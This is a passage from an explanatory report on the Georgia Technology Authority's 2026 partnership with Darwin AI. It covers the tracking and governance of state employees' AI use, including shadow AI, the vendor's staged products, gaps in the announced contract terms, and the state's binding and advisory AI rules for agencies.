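# Georgia's agreement with Darwin AI on guardrails for AI use in state government

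## The state technology authority, the company and the problem of untracked AI use

On 5 June 2026 the Georgia Technology Authority (GTA) and Darwin AI announced a partnership to track and govern how state agencies use artificial intelligence. GTA sets IT policy and security rules for the executive agencies of the US state of Georgia, and Darwin AI is a startup that sells AI governance software to governments. Their joint announcement, Darwin AI's *Georgia lays the foundation for responsible AI in state government* (2026), describes two stages. GTA and the agencies first manage AI policy, data and records through a product called Darwin Govern. Agencies later build automated workflows with a second product, Darwin LaunchPad.

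The partners speak of putting "guardrails" in place before the tools. *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI ‘Guardrails’ With Darwin*, an article in the public-sector IT magazine Government Technology, defines the word as "rules, policies and constraints". Here it covers the rules on how state staff may use AI and the software controls that apply them. In AI research, the word often refers to the safety training that a developer builds into a model, which the Georgia deal does not touch. The deal also does not regulate private companies, which the state legislature handles separately. In 2026 the legislature passed one bill that would require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and another that would keep a human in charge of deciding whether insurance covers a medical procedure, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia wrestles with how to govern AI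 without stifling innovation* (2026) reported.

### GTA and its powers

The Georgia Technology Authority (GTA), created in 2000, runs much of the technology that state employees use. Its shared IT services cover 85 agencies in the executive branch, along with over 1,300 bodies at state and local level. Agencies reported $1.1 billion in IT spending to GTA for fiscal year 2025.

Shawnzia Thomas, the state's chief information officer (CIO), leads the authority. Under the Georgia Code's *Chief Information Officer; Appointment and Removal; Compensation; Powers and Duties* (2022), the CIO also serves as GTA's executive director. A majority of the authority's members, not the governor, appoints the CIO and can remove her. Nikhil Deshpande, the chief digital and AI officer, runs the AI programme. Both still held their posts on 12 November 2026, when *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook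 for state’s local governments* (Quinlan, 2026) described a 53-page AI guide that Deshpande had written for cities and counties.

GTA's AI rules rest on its general powers over technology. Section 50-25-4 of the state code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets GTA set technology and security policies for all agencies, audit their technology, require periodic reports and oversee projects that cost more than $1 million. It also lets GTA waive its own policies for a particular agency. The section gives GTA only a coordinating power over the legislature, the courts and the university system. GTA's annual IT report omits those three and the officials elected statewide. "Statewide" AI governance therefore probably covers only the agencies that answer to the governor.

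Even so, GTA has more legal authority than many of its counterparts. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported on a survey of AI officials in 33 states and territories by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). About 97% of respondents said their states had AI policies or guidance, and 83% had a process for reviewing proposed uses. Only 44% could set AI policy for the whole state government on their own, and just over half could enforce it. Three quarters named a lack of staff as one of their biggest challenges, but StateScoop did not break the answers down by state, so it is unclear whether Georgia was among them. The power to audit AI tools is also of limited value when the auditor does not know which tools agencies are using.

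### Georgia's AI programme before the deal

The Georgia Technology Authority (GTA) set up its Office of Artificial Intelligence in November 2023 and formed working groups across agencies, according to GTA's *Georgia Innovation Lab officially opens* (2025). An AI Advisory Council followed in 2024, with 14 members by StateScoop's count. The council is scheduled to meet monthly to review policies and AI projects, and the public may attend the last meeting of each quarter, according to the office's *AI Advisory Council Meetings*. The office also wrote rules for staff and for purchasing. Thomas has presented the decision to lay this groundwork first as deliberate. "We didn't jump out and start using tools," she told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution in May 2026. "We wanted a foundation."

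One part of that foundation was an AI inventory, a list of the AI systems that the state uses or plans to use. The Georgia Technology Authority's entry for a NASCIO award, *All in favor, say “AI”*, lists an initial inventory among the authority's achievements up to April 2025. The slides for the council's meeting the following month, the Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence's *Georgia AI Advisory Council May 2025* (2025), name the inventory as a first-year initiative. They report progress on the policies, the training and the innovation lab, but not on the inventory. Neither document gives the number of systems. The initial inventory evidently did not give the state the overview it wanted, because Deshpande told Government Technology in June 2026 that work with Darwin would begin with "creating a statewide view" of AI use.

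The most visible piece of the programme is the Horizons Innovation Lab, which Governor Brian Kemp opened on 16 July 2025 at GTA's headquarters in Atlanta. Agencies, cities, counties and school systems can try out AI there before they commit to it. According to Government Technology's *Georgia's AI Lab Cooks Up Tech Ideas in New Test Kitchen*, participants take ethics training, then work in one of three sandboxes, separate test environments on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The sandboxes hold sample data from 19 technology firms that the state has vetted. If a test succeeds, the agency and the firm sign their own contract and put the product into service. Early projects included translation for the Department of Driver Services, a single sign-on service named MyGeorgia, and Scout, a chatbot that answers questions from an agency's private data. Darwin AI is not among the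 19 partners listed in the Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Year in Review*.

State employees across Georgia were already experimenting with AI before the lab, often without common rules, and those in early pilots kept asking for direction, according to Government Technology's *Georgia Moves to Expand AI Literacy Across State Agencies*. GTA responded with free online courses from InnovateUS, a nonprofit that trains public employees. The courses cover practical uses of generative AI, its risks and the protection of sensitive data, according to the Georgia Technology Authority's *New AI training helps employees use technology with confidence and care* (2025). In Government Technology's *‘AI Is a Team Sport’*, Thomas called AI literacy "the most critical characteristic of AI governance". Training can change how employees use AI, but GTA can't track that use through training.

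In 2025 the office offered agencies 500 licences for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations, under a pilot scheme it named the AI Pilot's License. To receive one, staff had to complete an InnovateUS training path that used the same courses. An enterprise licence puts the employee in a workspace that the organisation runs, which is an account area with its own terms for the data that people enter there. A personal ChatGPT account is a different workspace with different terms, even though the screen looks much the same.

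Spread evenly over 85 agencies, 500 licences come to fewer than six each. The Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence's unsigned post *Celebrating 1 Year of Horizons Innovation Lab* (2026) reports that employees used ChatGPT to research topics, summarise documents, draft communications and speed up software development, but it gives no figures for usage, time saved or mistakes. By May 2026 the lab was also testing Google's Gemini Enterprise, according to the council slides in the office's *Georgia AI Advisory Council May 2026* (2026).

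At a NASCIO conference in April 2026, Thomas talked about AI agents, systems that carry out several steps and take actions on a user's behalf. She told Government Technology that staff can now build agents quickly, and that GTA needed to know what they had built and what data the agents could reach. She now wanted a tool that would let the authority look at this "on a daily basis throughout state government". The Darwin announcement came about two months later.

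### Darwin AI

Noam Maital, the chief executive, and Asaf Fadida, the chief technology officer, founded Darwin AI in 2024, according to Washington Technology's *GovTech startup Darwin AI closes $15M Series A round* (2025). Maital previously founded and led Waycare, which supplied government agencies with AI software for traffic management and public safety, according to his profile in Founder Lodge's *Darwin AI*. Darwin AI is separate from DarwinAI, a Canadian visual inspection software developer that Apple acquired in 2024.

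Darwin raised $5 million in seed money in March 2025. In May it released an early product, a free interactive tool called AI Policy Wizard that helps local governments draft AI policies, according to a notice in the funding database Parsers VC. In October it raised another $15 million in a Series A round, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Insight Partners led the round, and the existing investors UpWest and Resolute Ventures took part. CTech's *Darwin AI raises $15 million Series A* reported total funding of $20 million and a staff of 15 in Texas and Tel Aviv. That is a small staff relative to 85 agencies, although the company planned to spend part of the new money on hiring.

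Darwin describes its platform as "built exclusively for state and local government". At the time of its Series A, it had customers in Texas, Ohio, California, Illinois and Washington. Georgia was a larger opportunity because a central authority could extend the product to a whole executive branch.

Much of the published information about Darwin comes from the company itself or from the magazine Government Technology, which has ties to it. Dustin Haisler, Darwin's chief AI officer, used to work for e.Republic, the magazine's publisher. The magazine put Darwin on its 2026 GovTech 100 list, and Darwin publicised the honour. The magazine also hosted an AI summit with GTA in December 2024. These ties don't make its reporting wrong, but its article on the Georgia deal relies on the announcement and on emailed answers from Deshpande. The article is therefore good evidence of what the state intends,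 but not an independent check on the software.

### Shadow AI, embedded AI and the purchasing review

Darwin's case to its customers starts with shadow AI, which means AI tools, accounts or features that staff use for work without their employer's approval or knowledge. For example, a caseworker might paste a long letter from a resident into her personal ChatGPT account and ask for a summary. The resident's details would then be in an account that the agency does not run, and nobody in the IT department would know.

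Embedded AI arrives inside software that an agency already uses. For example, a supplier might update a permitting system that an office has run for years, adding a button that summarises applications, and clerks might start using it. Deshpande told Government Technology that AI capabilities were "appearing in software products faster than organizations can track them". His guide for local governments lists human resources platforms, cybersecurity products, permitting systems and document-management tools as places to look for such features, Quinlan reported. Embedded AI can be entirely legitimate, but it is also shadow AI if staff use it for work and the agency has never approved it or does not know that it exists.

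GTA's AI standard already requires agencies to go through a Business Solutions Review before they procure an AI tool. The review is triggered by a purchase, so none took place for the caseworker, who bought nothing. The permitting office bought its system before the summary button existed, and the update that added the button came under the old contract. A renewal might give the agency another chance to ask questions, possibly years later.

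Staff can also create new uses of a tool after its approval. Thomas mentioned approvingly that an administrative employee at GTA had recently built an AI agent to help with the agency's travel planning. Nothing about this was improper, but it shows how easily an employee can create a new automated process. GTA would not have learned that the agent existed by reviewing the underlying product.

The amount of government AI use that goes untracked is much less certain. Darwin AI says more than 60% of government AI use runs through unsanctioned tools, a figure it attributes to its work with agencies across the country. CTech repeated the figure without giving a sample size or method. Agencies that talk to a vendor of AI tracking software are unlikely to be typical, and because the figure is a share of usage rather than of employees, a few heavy users could account for most of it. The evidence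 for Georgia itself is even less precise. In August 2025, the Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence wrote in a notice on its *News* page that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were "showing up across state government". This is evidence that the tools had spread, but not of how much of their use was approved.

To find the caseworker's chatbot, an agency has to look at the device she uses. If she uses a managed endpoint, which is a device the IT department controls, such as a state-issued laptop, the department can install software that records which AI services she opens. But it doesn't control her personal phone. The agency also needs to know which account she used, because a visit to ChatGPT could be through her own account or the state's licensed one. To find the permitting system's new button, the agency instead has to check supplier notices, contracts and the settings of software it has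 owned for years.

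## What the June 2026 agreement says and what has followed

The joint announcement from Darwin AI (2026) and Deshpande's answers to Government Technology three days later explain the order of the work fairly well but give almost no information about its size, cost or timing.

### The two stages

According to the announcement, the partnership would begin "immediately" with three tasks: giving GTA a view of AI use across the agencies, which the partners call "enterprise visibility"; setting governance standards that make clear who is accountable for that use; and creating an operating model for supporting agencies. The partners did not define "operating model", but the term usually covers who approves a tool, who responds when the software flags a problem and who pays. Since the operating model was one of the initial tasks, GTA had probably not settled those matters when it announced the deal.

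Darwin Govern is the product for this stage, and the partners treat the work as part of security. They wrote that Georgia applies the same discipline to AI as to its other technology, based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Once the guardrails are in place, agencies "will be positioned to" use Darwin LaunchPad to build agentic workflows, which are processes run by AI agents. That wording does not commit any agency to using LaunchPad. The partners also set no date for the move to LaunchPad and no test for when the guardrails are ready, so an agency in a hurry could argue that a written policy and a partial list of tools are enough.

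This "foundation-first" order, with Govern installed before LaunchPad, suits Darwin's business as well as Georgia's caution. Every LaunchPad workflow runs on top of Govern, according to *AI Visibility, Control, and Compliance for State & Local Government*, a product page from Carahsoft, which resells Darwin's software to governments. An agency that wants the workflows therefore needs Govern, and a state that already has Govern is an obvious customer for LaunchPad. Maital said in the announcement that he looked forward to helping more states follow Georgia's model. The order also makes practical sense, because an agency that does not know which AI tools its staff use will struggle to supervise AI agents.

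### From written policy to daily oversight

Georgia had written rules on AI before it chose Darwin. Deshpande told Government Technology that the company would help turn them into "day-to-day oversight processes". Agencies should then find it easier to evaluate AI tools, document approved uses, manage risk and stay accountable as use grows. He gave no example, but the caseworker who pastes residents' letters into ChatGPT can serve as one.

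Suppose her manager decides that summarising letters is a good use of AI. The agency would have to evaluate a tool for the job by finding out what personal details the letters contain, which workspace would hold them and what the supplier may do with them afterwards. If the answers were acceptable, the agency would record its approval. Deshpande spoke of documenting approved uses, which takes more work than listing approved tools. An agency might allow staff to summarise letters in ChatGPT Enterprise but forbid them to decide benefit claims with it, and an employee could not learn this from a list that only named ChatGPT Enterprise as approved. A useful entry would also give the purpose, the permitted data and the name of the responsible official.

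The work continues after approval. When a supplier adds a summary button to a permitting system, someone has to notice the change and decide whether the old approval covers it. The agency can then allow the feature, restrict it or switch it off. Someone also has to be accountable if a clerk relies on a faulty summary. Software can prompt officials to make these decisions and record them, but it can't determine whether a summary is reliable enough for a permit decision, so the agencies will need people with the time and knowledge to judge. That may be difficult, because many state AI officials told NASCIO they were short of staff.

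GTA may also revise its rules in the same year that it starts building them into software. The state's AI Advisory Council met on 14 May 2026, three weeks before the announcement. The meeting slides, *Georgia AI Advisory Council* (Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), do not mention Darwin, but under goals for fiscal year 2027 they propose to "revisit existing policies, standards, and guidelines". Each revision could mean new settings in Govern and new instructions for agencies. A working group was also still considering how long agencies should keep logs of generative AI use. GTA will need to settle that before it relies on a product that records what employees do with AI.

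### How GTA plans to judge the deal

Deshpande said Georgia would judge the deal by more than the "number of AI tools deployed". He named three factors in the state's return on investment: visibility into agencies' AI use, compliance with standards, and less risk from unapproved AI. He also said the state should be able to expand its use of AI without damaging public trust. He gave no baseline, target or current figure for any of these measures. The table lists what GTA could count for each, and the closest thing to a baseline in GTA's and Darwin's public statements.

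| Measure | What GTA could count | Closest thing to a starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility into AI use | Agencies and managed endpoints that Govern covers; AI systems in the inventory | GTA has reported an initial inventory, but not its size |
| Compliance with standards | Agencies with an AI policy; tools that have passed a review | The May 2026 council slides mention agency AI policies, but not how many exist |
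| Less risk from unapproved AI | Unapproved tools and accounts in use; sensitive data that staff enter into them | Darwin's national estimate that over 60% of use is unsanctioned, with no figure for Georgia |
| Public trust | Residents' answers to a repeated survey; complaints about AI | No figure |

Even with good data, the count of unapproved tools would be easy to misread. Suppose an agency knows of five unapproved AI tools, then installs monitoring software and finds 40. It approves 15 and blocks 20, which leaves five. The official count is unchanged, although staff now use far fewer unapproved tools. A report written before the approvals and blocks would have shown an eightfold increase, which would have looked like a sharp rise in risk when the agency had in fact become better at detecting the tools.

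The fall from 40 to five would need checking too. The 15 approvals reduce risk only if someone reviewed the tools properly, and some employees may now use the 20 blocked tools on their personal phones. To show that risk has fallen, GTA would need to monitor a set of devices before it starts blocking tools, compare later figures from the same devices with that period, and report the numbers of approved and blocked tools separately.

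Changes in public trust are even harder to attribute to the deal. An AI scandal in another state could lower trust, as could a badly designed chatbot unrelated to Darwin. Deshpande defined success most broadly as an environment where agencies can "innovate with confidence" because governance and oversight mechanisms are already in place. GTA could meet that definition by putting the mechanisms in place, even if they don't work well.

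### Missing contract terms

The announcement doesn't give a price, contract length, purchasing route, number of agencies or devices, or rollout dates, and neither do Deshpande's answers or the later statements by GTA and Darwin. Without a price, nobody outside the deal can work out the return on investment that Deshpande wants to measure. Because the number of devices is also unknown, "statewide" could mean software on the laptops of all 85 executive agencies or a trial inside GTA.

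Other GTA deals have come with more detail. In December 2025, Albany CEO's *Civic Roundtable Launches with the Georgia Technology Authority* (2025) described an agreement with Civic Roundtable, which sells coordination software to governments. GTA would use the product across nearly 100 state agencies to help them meet new accessibility standards by April 2026. Anyone could check in May whether that had happened, but the Darwin announcement contains nothing an outsider could check in the same way.

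The purchasing route affects what the state had to write down. In a competitive tender, the state would normally publish its requirements and compare several bids. The announcement's subtitle describes GTA as "selecting" Darwin, but the text does not mention any competitors. Governments can also buy through cooperative contracts, in which one public body negotiates terms that many others use. In a later, undated post, Darwin AI listed three such routes through Carahsoft: NASPO ValuePoint, TIPS and OMNIA Partners.

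Georgia has its own agreement with Carahsoft. The Georgia Department of Administrative Services' *GA DOAS Amendment 5* requires most executive agencies to get GTA's approval before buying under that agreement, but exempts several bodies, including the Department of Education and the university system. If agencies bought Darwin separately this way, GTA would at least know which ones had done so. If GTA instead bought the software once for everyone, it would have to pay from its own budget or charge the agencies.

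Another possible purchasing route is a bulk agreement negotiated by Texas, which other states can use through interstate contracts. Darwin publicised it in *The Nation’s First Bulk Purchase Agreement for AI Governance*, a sponsored article in Government Technology. The article mentions the Georgia partnership as a past event, so Georgia is unlikely to have used the Texas agreement for a purchase in June, although it could use it for later purchases. Darwin has not linked the Georgia deal to any of these routes. State purchasing records and GTA board papers are the obvious places to look for the terms, and GTA accepts open records requests.

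### The rollout since June

The words "selects" and "partnership" show that GTA has chosen Darwin AI and that the two organisations intend to work together. Govern may not yet be running on employees' laptops, since a state can choose a supplier months before it signs a contract, installs the software or enforces any rules with it.

GTA's clearest statement since then came on 23 July, when the Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence wrote in a post on the innovation lab's first anniversary that the partnership "has helped us build the foundation to operationalizing AI governance". The statement carries some weight because it comes from the customer. But it came only seven weeks after the announcement, and the post does not name an agency that uses Govern or describe anything the software has found. The quoted words could equally describe a planning exercise or a trial on real devices.

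Darwin's own statements are no more specific. After the June deal, Darwin AI announced Darwin Enterprise, a version of its platform for whole states and other large organisations. It lets a central IT authority oversee AI everywhere while each agency manages its own tools and rules. Georgia would need something like this for a statewide rollout. Darwin said it had developed the new features "over recent months", so some may have been unfinished when GTA chose the company. Darwin listed the Georgia partnership among its recent milestones but did not say that Georgia was using the Enterprise version. The "tens of thousands of endpoints" it mentioned refers to the product's capacity, not the number of devices in Georgia.

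The sponsored article on the Texas agreement is also vague about Georgia. In it, Darwin says it partnered with GTA to "help establish" Georgia's governance strategy. The article names three Texas state agencies that the company works with, including the Department of Public Safety, but no Georgia agency apart from GTA.

The Advisory Council's May slides gave August 2026 as the date of its next meeting, a likely occasion to discuss progress. The Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence's *Past Events* lists training sessions and workshops between mid-July and mid-November, but no council meeting. This is weak evidence that the council did not meet, because most of its monthly meetings are closed to the public. The published record has also had gaps before, as the office's *Past AI Advisory Council Meetings* lists 11 meetings for the 18 months from April 2024 to September 2025.

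The Georgia Technology Authority's *News Releases* lists items on awards, broadband grants and the annual IT report up to 17 November 2026, but none of the titles mentions Darwin either. The annual report may be the next good source of figures. GTA released the last two in February 2025 and March 2026, so another should follow in early 2027. But if it covers only the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, it will include less than a month of the partnership.

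In an April 2025 roadmap, GTA's Office of Artificial Intelligence proposed informing the public more directly through a "transparency portal", a website or dashboard that would explain how the government uses AI and who oversees it. The portal could include results from Govern. In November 2026, the main menu of the office's website had no entry for such a portal.

On 12 November, GTA's leaders and Maital were on the same conference programme in Atlanta. According to Government Technology's *Georgia Emerging Technology Summit* (2026), Deshpande's update on the state's AI work would cover new policies, training, the innovation lab, the vendor intake process and TaskHub, one of GTA's own AI products. The description does not mention Darwin. Maital was listed on a separate AI governance panel with officials from Fulton County and Athens-Clarke County, moderated by GTA's deputy chief information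 security officer.

Maital also had a slot titled "From AI Policy to Real-Time Control in 30 Days" in a demonstration session that Deshpande moderated. The title is a vendor's sales claim, and the programme does not connect it to Georgia. The session took place 160 days after the June announcement. Darwin would have had a strong reason to advertise it if Georgia had gone from policy to control in 30 days, so its silence suggests a slower or smaller rollout. Alternatively, GTA may prefer to keep details of its security software private.

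### The Local Government AI Playbook

Deshpande's guide for cities and counties, the Local Government AI Playbook, came out at the same conference. Dar'shun Kendrick, a Democratic state representative, had asked GTA for it, and she moderated the launch panel. The other speakers were Catherine Hardrick, a council member in Snellville, and Michael Caldwell, the mayor of Woodstock, who also sits on GTA's board.

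The playbook is for local governments that have no AI team, no formal AI policy or too little money to develop their own. As Quinlan reported, Deshpande advises them to write policies, make an inventory of the AI they already have, form an oversight committee and train their employees before buying AI products. Once the central guardrails exist, individual departments can try out their own ideas. They should start with a problem they need to solve and then consider whether AI would help, instead of buying a product because it is available. AI should support employees' professional judgement, not replace the employees. The playbook includes templates that a city can adapt, along with advice on AI agents.

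The playbook follows the same order as the Darwin deal, with guardrails first and wider use afterwards, but this does not show that it came from the deal. Quinlan's article does not mention Darwin, and no one from the company was on the launch panel. The Georgia Office of Artificial Intelligence had already put "exportable playbooks" on its roadmap in April 2025, 14 months before the deal was announced. Thomas was also describing Georgia's approach as foundation-first before the deal. It seems more likely that GTA chose a supplier whose pitch matched its existing approach than that it learned the approach from Darwin.

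A small city can follow much of this advice without buying monitoring software, but its inventory would then miss any personal AI accounts that staff didn't mention.

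## The written AI rules that Georgia wants to enforce

Deshpande's playbook is optional for cities and counties, but most executive agencies must follow GTA's AI rules. He wants Darwin to help turn those rules into daily oversight. GTA issues them as policies, standards and guidelines, only some of which are binding.

### Policies, standards and guidelines

The Georgia Technology Authority's *Information Technology Policies and Standards* (2007) defines policies, standards and guidelines. A policy is a general statement of direction or principle that GTA's board must approve. A standard is a specific requirement, such as a procedure that agencies must follow. The state CIO can issue a standard without the board's approval, usually after the Georgia CIO Council has commented on a draft. A guideline is a recommendation. Agencies must comply with policies and standards but may disregard guidelines,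 according to GTA's *About the PSGs*.

The letters at the start of a document's number show its type. PS-23-001 is the state's AI policy, SS-23-002 and SS-25-001 are AI standards, and GS-25-001 is a guideline for staff who use generative AI.

GTA's authority to issue these rules comes from the same section of state law that lets it audit agencies and demand reports. In the AI policy, GTA cites paragraphs 8, 20 and 28 of that section. In the Georgia Code's *General powers* (2018), paragraph 20 covers technology security policies and standards, and paragraph 28 covers specifications for any technology that an agency buys, licenses or leases. Paragraph 8 covers only the IT plans that agencies submit to GTA. The general power to set technology policies and standards is in paragraph 9, so GTA seems to have cited paragraph 8 by mistake. This probably makes no legal difference, since GTA has the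 power either way.

None of these paragraphs mentions AI. GTA wrote its AI rules under the general power over technology that the legislature gave it, so it can tighten them without a new law, and a future board or CIO could loosen them the same way.

### Review before purchase

The policy itself, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Responsible Use* (2023) from the Georgia Technology Authority (GTA), is two sentences long, apart from its definitions and references. Agencies must submit all AI systems, applications, tools and services, including AI features built into other products, to GTA for review before procuring them. They must also follow state policies and standards whenever they implement or use technology that contains AI.

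GTA first issued PS-23-001 in October 2023, but the current version has a review date of 21 August 2026. An earlier version from the Georgia Technology Authority, with a review date of 15 January 2025, differs in several ways:

| Subject | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Tools that generate new content, such as text or images | Any machine-based system that infers how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
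| AI inside other products | No specific mention | Agencies must submit it for review |
| When state AI rules apply | When agencies implement technology that uses AI | When agencies implement or use such technology |
| Outside frameworks | None listed | NIST's guidance on AI risk, and GovRAMP, a security programme for cloud services |

The new definition matters for systems that don't generate text or images, such as software an agency might buy to score benefit claims for signs of fraud. The score is a prediction, so the current definition clearly covers this software, while the earlier one arguably did not.

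The clause on built-in features covers embedded AI only at the time of purchase. An agency that buys a new permitting system with an AI summary button must now send the system to GTA for review first, but a button added later in an update does not require that review. Clerks who use the added button must still follow the state's other AI rules, because the policy's second sentence now covers use as well.

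The review date falls 11 weeks after the Darwin announcement, but there is no evidence that the deal prompted the changes. Neither version mentions Darwin, and GTA could have made the edits at any time between the two review dates. In its slides, the AI Advisory Council had also proposed revisiting the state's AI policies in May, before the partners announced the deal. GTA's board papers might settle the question. Under the 2007 procedure, the CIO can make minor corrections to a policy with the approval of the board's chair, but a broader definition of AI probably needed the full board's approval.

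### Rules for using generative AI

The most detailed requirements are in SS-25-001, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025. It applies to staff who use commercial products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The authority numbered the PDF copy PS-25-001, as if it were a policy rather than a standard, but uses SS-25-001 on the web version and in its other AI documents.

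The caseworker who pastes a resident's letter into her personal ChatGPT account would break at least two of these rules. Staff must sign in to AI tools with state-issued credentials for state business, unless their agency's technology leaders authorise a personal email address. They also may not enter personally identifiable information (PII), protected health information or other regulated data without formal approval from GTA's Office of Artificial Intelligence. A letter with the resident's name and Social Security number would need that approval.

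Suppose she obtained approval and used a state account. Before anyone used the summary officially, "qualified personnel" would have to review it. GTA defines them as subject-matter staff who would have been responsible for the work without the AI tool. The caseworker would probably qualify, so she could check her own summary. The reviewer would then know the case, but the rule does not guarantee that a second person would check the summary.

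She would then have to label the summary with the tool's name, a short description of the prompt or task, and the reviewer's name. Her agency would have to keep a record of the prompt, the response and the review, and the public might later be able to request that record.

Even GTA has not always followed its own labelling format. *Red Light, Green Light* (Georgia Technology Authority, 2025) summarised the new rules for staff a month after the standard took effect. A note at the end discloses that ChatGPT generated the first draft and that staff of "DSGa" edited it, but does not name the individual reviewer. The lapse is trivial, but it shows how easily people can miss a rule they have to remember each time they write something.

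SS-25-001 also gives agencies several duties of their own:

- **Inventory:** Each agency must keep a current list of the generative AI systems it uses or plans to use, including pilots and tools in development. It sends the list to GTA with its annual technology report, known as STARR, and GTA combines the lists into a statewide catalogue.
- **Audits:** Agencies must audit their generative AI systems every year for accuracy, bias and security weaknesses.
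- **Incidents:** Agencies must report significant incidents to the Office of Artificial Intelligence within 48 hours.
- **Contracts:** Agencies need GTA's approval before they buy generative AI. Their contracts must cover auditing, explanations of how the system works, documentation of the model, data retention and intellectual property.

GTA did not define a "significant" incident or specify whether the 48 hours start when the incident happens or when the agency discovers it. If they start when it happens, an agency that learns in March that an employee exposed residents' data in January has already missed the deadline. Because the inventory is annual, a tool that an agency adopts just after filing its report may not reach GTA's catalogue for nearly a year. Software that continuously looks for AI tools could help most with this delay, but it could not easily establish whether a reviewer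 had read a summary carefully.

SS-25-001 covers only generative AI. An older standard from the Georgia Technology Authority (2023), SS-23-002, also covers other kinds, including the fraud-scoring software. It requires agencies to report "all tools using AI components" to GTA, whether or not they have bought anything. This requirement covers the permitting system's new button, but it depends on someone at the agency noticing the button and emailing GTA. Each agency must also appoint a staff member responsible for compliance.

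The older standard has stronger penalties as well. The state CIO or GTA's information security office can order an agency to stop using an AI tool whose output threatens privacy, security or the state's reputation. The agency must shut the tool down immediately, so it needs a plan for continuing its work without the tool. Employees who break the standard can lose their jobs, and suppliers can lose their contracts. Under SS-25-001, GTA threatens only to revoke access to tools and take unspecified "additional oversight actions".

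The two standards also differ on who can approve the use of sensitive data. SS-23-002 leaves the decision to the "appropriate agency authority" and requires protection such as encryption or anonymisation. SS-25-001 requires approval from the Office of Artificial Intelligence. The SS-25-001 rule presumably applies to ChatGPT because it is newer and more specific, but neither standard includes a rule for resolving conflicts between them. GTA would have to decide whose approval is required before it configured software to warn or block employees.

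### The traffic-light table

SS-25-001 includes a table of ten common uses of generative AI, such as writing code, translating documents and answering residents' questions. For each use, GTA gives examples of what is acceptable (green), what is acceptable under certain conditions (yellow) and what is prohibited (red). One example of each colour is:

| Colour | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable | Summarising meeting notes or internal memos, with attribution |
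| Yellow | Conditional | Launching a public chatbot, but only after a review for bias and safety |
| Red | Prohibited | Using AI to make legal, disciplinary or eligibility decisions |

The colours apply to uses of AI, not products, so the same chatbot can be green for suggesting policy wording and red for deciding benefit claims. An agency with a log showing that an employee opened ChatGPT would also need to know what she asked and how she used the answer to tell which colour applies.

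The standard's general rules still apply to green uses. For example, an employee who uses AI to summarise a meeting must have the summary reviewed before anyone uses it officially. Red uses are not always banned outright. In the data analysis row, GTA prohibits using generative AI on PII, but elsewhere in the standard it allows this with formal approval. The caseworker therefore probably can't use generative AI for the letter without that approval.

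### Approval of tools and versions

Deshpande wants agencies to document approved uses, but the Georgia Technology Authority's (GTA's) documents are inconsistent about what needs approval. GTA's *Guidelines for state entities when using Generative AI* (GS-25-001, 2025) tells employees to use only tools that GTA has vetted. In its August 2025 post, GTA told agencies to request "conditional approval" before using generative AI regularly, even for transcription or note-taking. The State of Georgia's *Guidance for the Use of AI Tools* invites agencies to browse the state website's catalogue of approved tools by use.

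The binding standard, SS-25-001, is less strict than the guideline. It requires advance approval when an agency buys generative AI, but on conditional approval it states only that agencies "can" request conditional approval for specific uses. If an employee opens a free ChatGPT account with her state email address, enters nothing sensitive, and follows the rules on review, labels and records, she would be disregarding the guideline but might not be violating the standard. Her agency would still have to report the tool to GTA under SS-23-002.

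One of Deshpande's measures of success for the Darwin deal is less risk from unapproved AI, but this ambiguity means a count of unapproved tools could include this employee's account or leave it out. GTA could remove the ambiguity by moving the vetting requirement from the guideline into a standard.

Under the guideline, GTA's approval of one version of an AI model does not necessarily extend to others, and GTA can withdraw an approval. This makes sense because a new version may handle data differently or make different mistakes. But a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name or screen. If GTA applied the rule strictly, staff would have to stop using the chatbot until someone had checked the new model. The guideline gives no procedure for this, and a list of approved tools would need constant updating.

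The guideline and the standard also conflict on labelling. Under the guideline, employees need not cite AI that only helped them brainstorm, but the standard requires a label on content that AI "generated or assisted". The standard takes precedence because it is binding. An employee who has read only the guideline could easily omit a required label, and so could a company that used the guideline to configure the state's software.

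### What "statewide" leaves out

GTA uses the same definition of "agency" in PS-23-001, SS-23-002 and SS-25-001. It covers every state department, board, commission and authority except:

- the courts and the legislature, including agencies within those branches;
- the University System of Georgia;
- the Georgia Department of Defense, which includes the state's National Guard;
- departments led by elected constitutional officers, such as the secretary of state, the attorney general and the commissioner of labor;
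- an authority that the Georgia Technology Authority identifies as the Georgia Superior Court Clerks' Cooperative Authority.

The definition comes from state law, so GTA could not remove the exclusions by rewriting its AI policy. It appears in the Georgia Code's *Establishment of Georgia Technology Authority* (2018) and is unchanged in a more recent copy from Counsel Stack. The excluded bodies include some large holders of personal data, such as the Department of Labor, which handles unemployment claims, and the secretary of state's office, which keeps voter records.

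In 2001 the state's attorney general concluded that the elected officers' departments could set their own technology policies but had to follow GTA's standards, and GTA repeated this in its 2007 document. The legal definition of "agency" did not exclude those departments at the time, but it now does, so GTA's AI standards probably no longer bind them. The notes to the Georgia Code's *General Powers* (2021) still list the 2001 opinion but don't explain how it fits the newer definition.

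Georgia Tech, which is excluded from GTA's rules as part of the University System, has its own approval process for AI tools. Its *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) requires employees to submit a tool through a central form before they use it for any institute work. It also bars them from buying an unapproved tool or accepting its terms of service. That wording covers free accounts, which GTA's binding standard does not clearly cover.

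No public source shows whether the Darwin deployment covers the same bodies as the rules. Darwin AI used the words "statewide" and "GTA and its agencies" in the June announcement, and Deshpande told Government Technology about AI use "across state government", but neither listed the bodies involved. The simplest assumption is that Govern will cover some or all of the agencies that the rules bind, because GTA cannot use its AI policy to make the courts or the universities install it. Other bodies could still join voluntarily. For instance, state law lets GTA contract with local governments that want its services.

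### Federal pressure and the state's own AI

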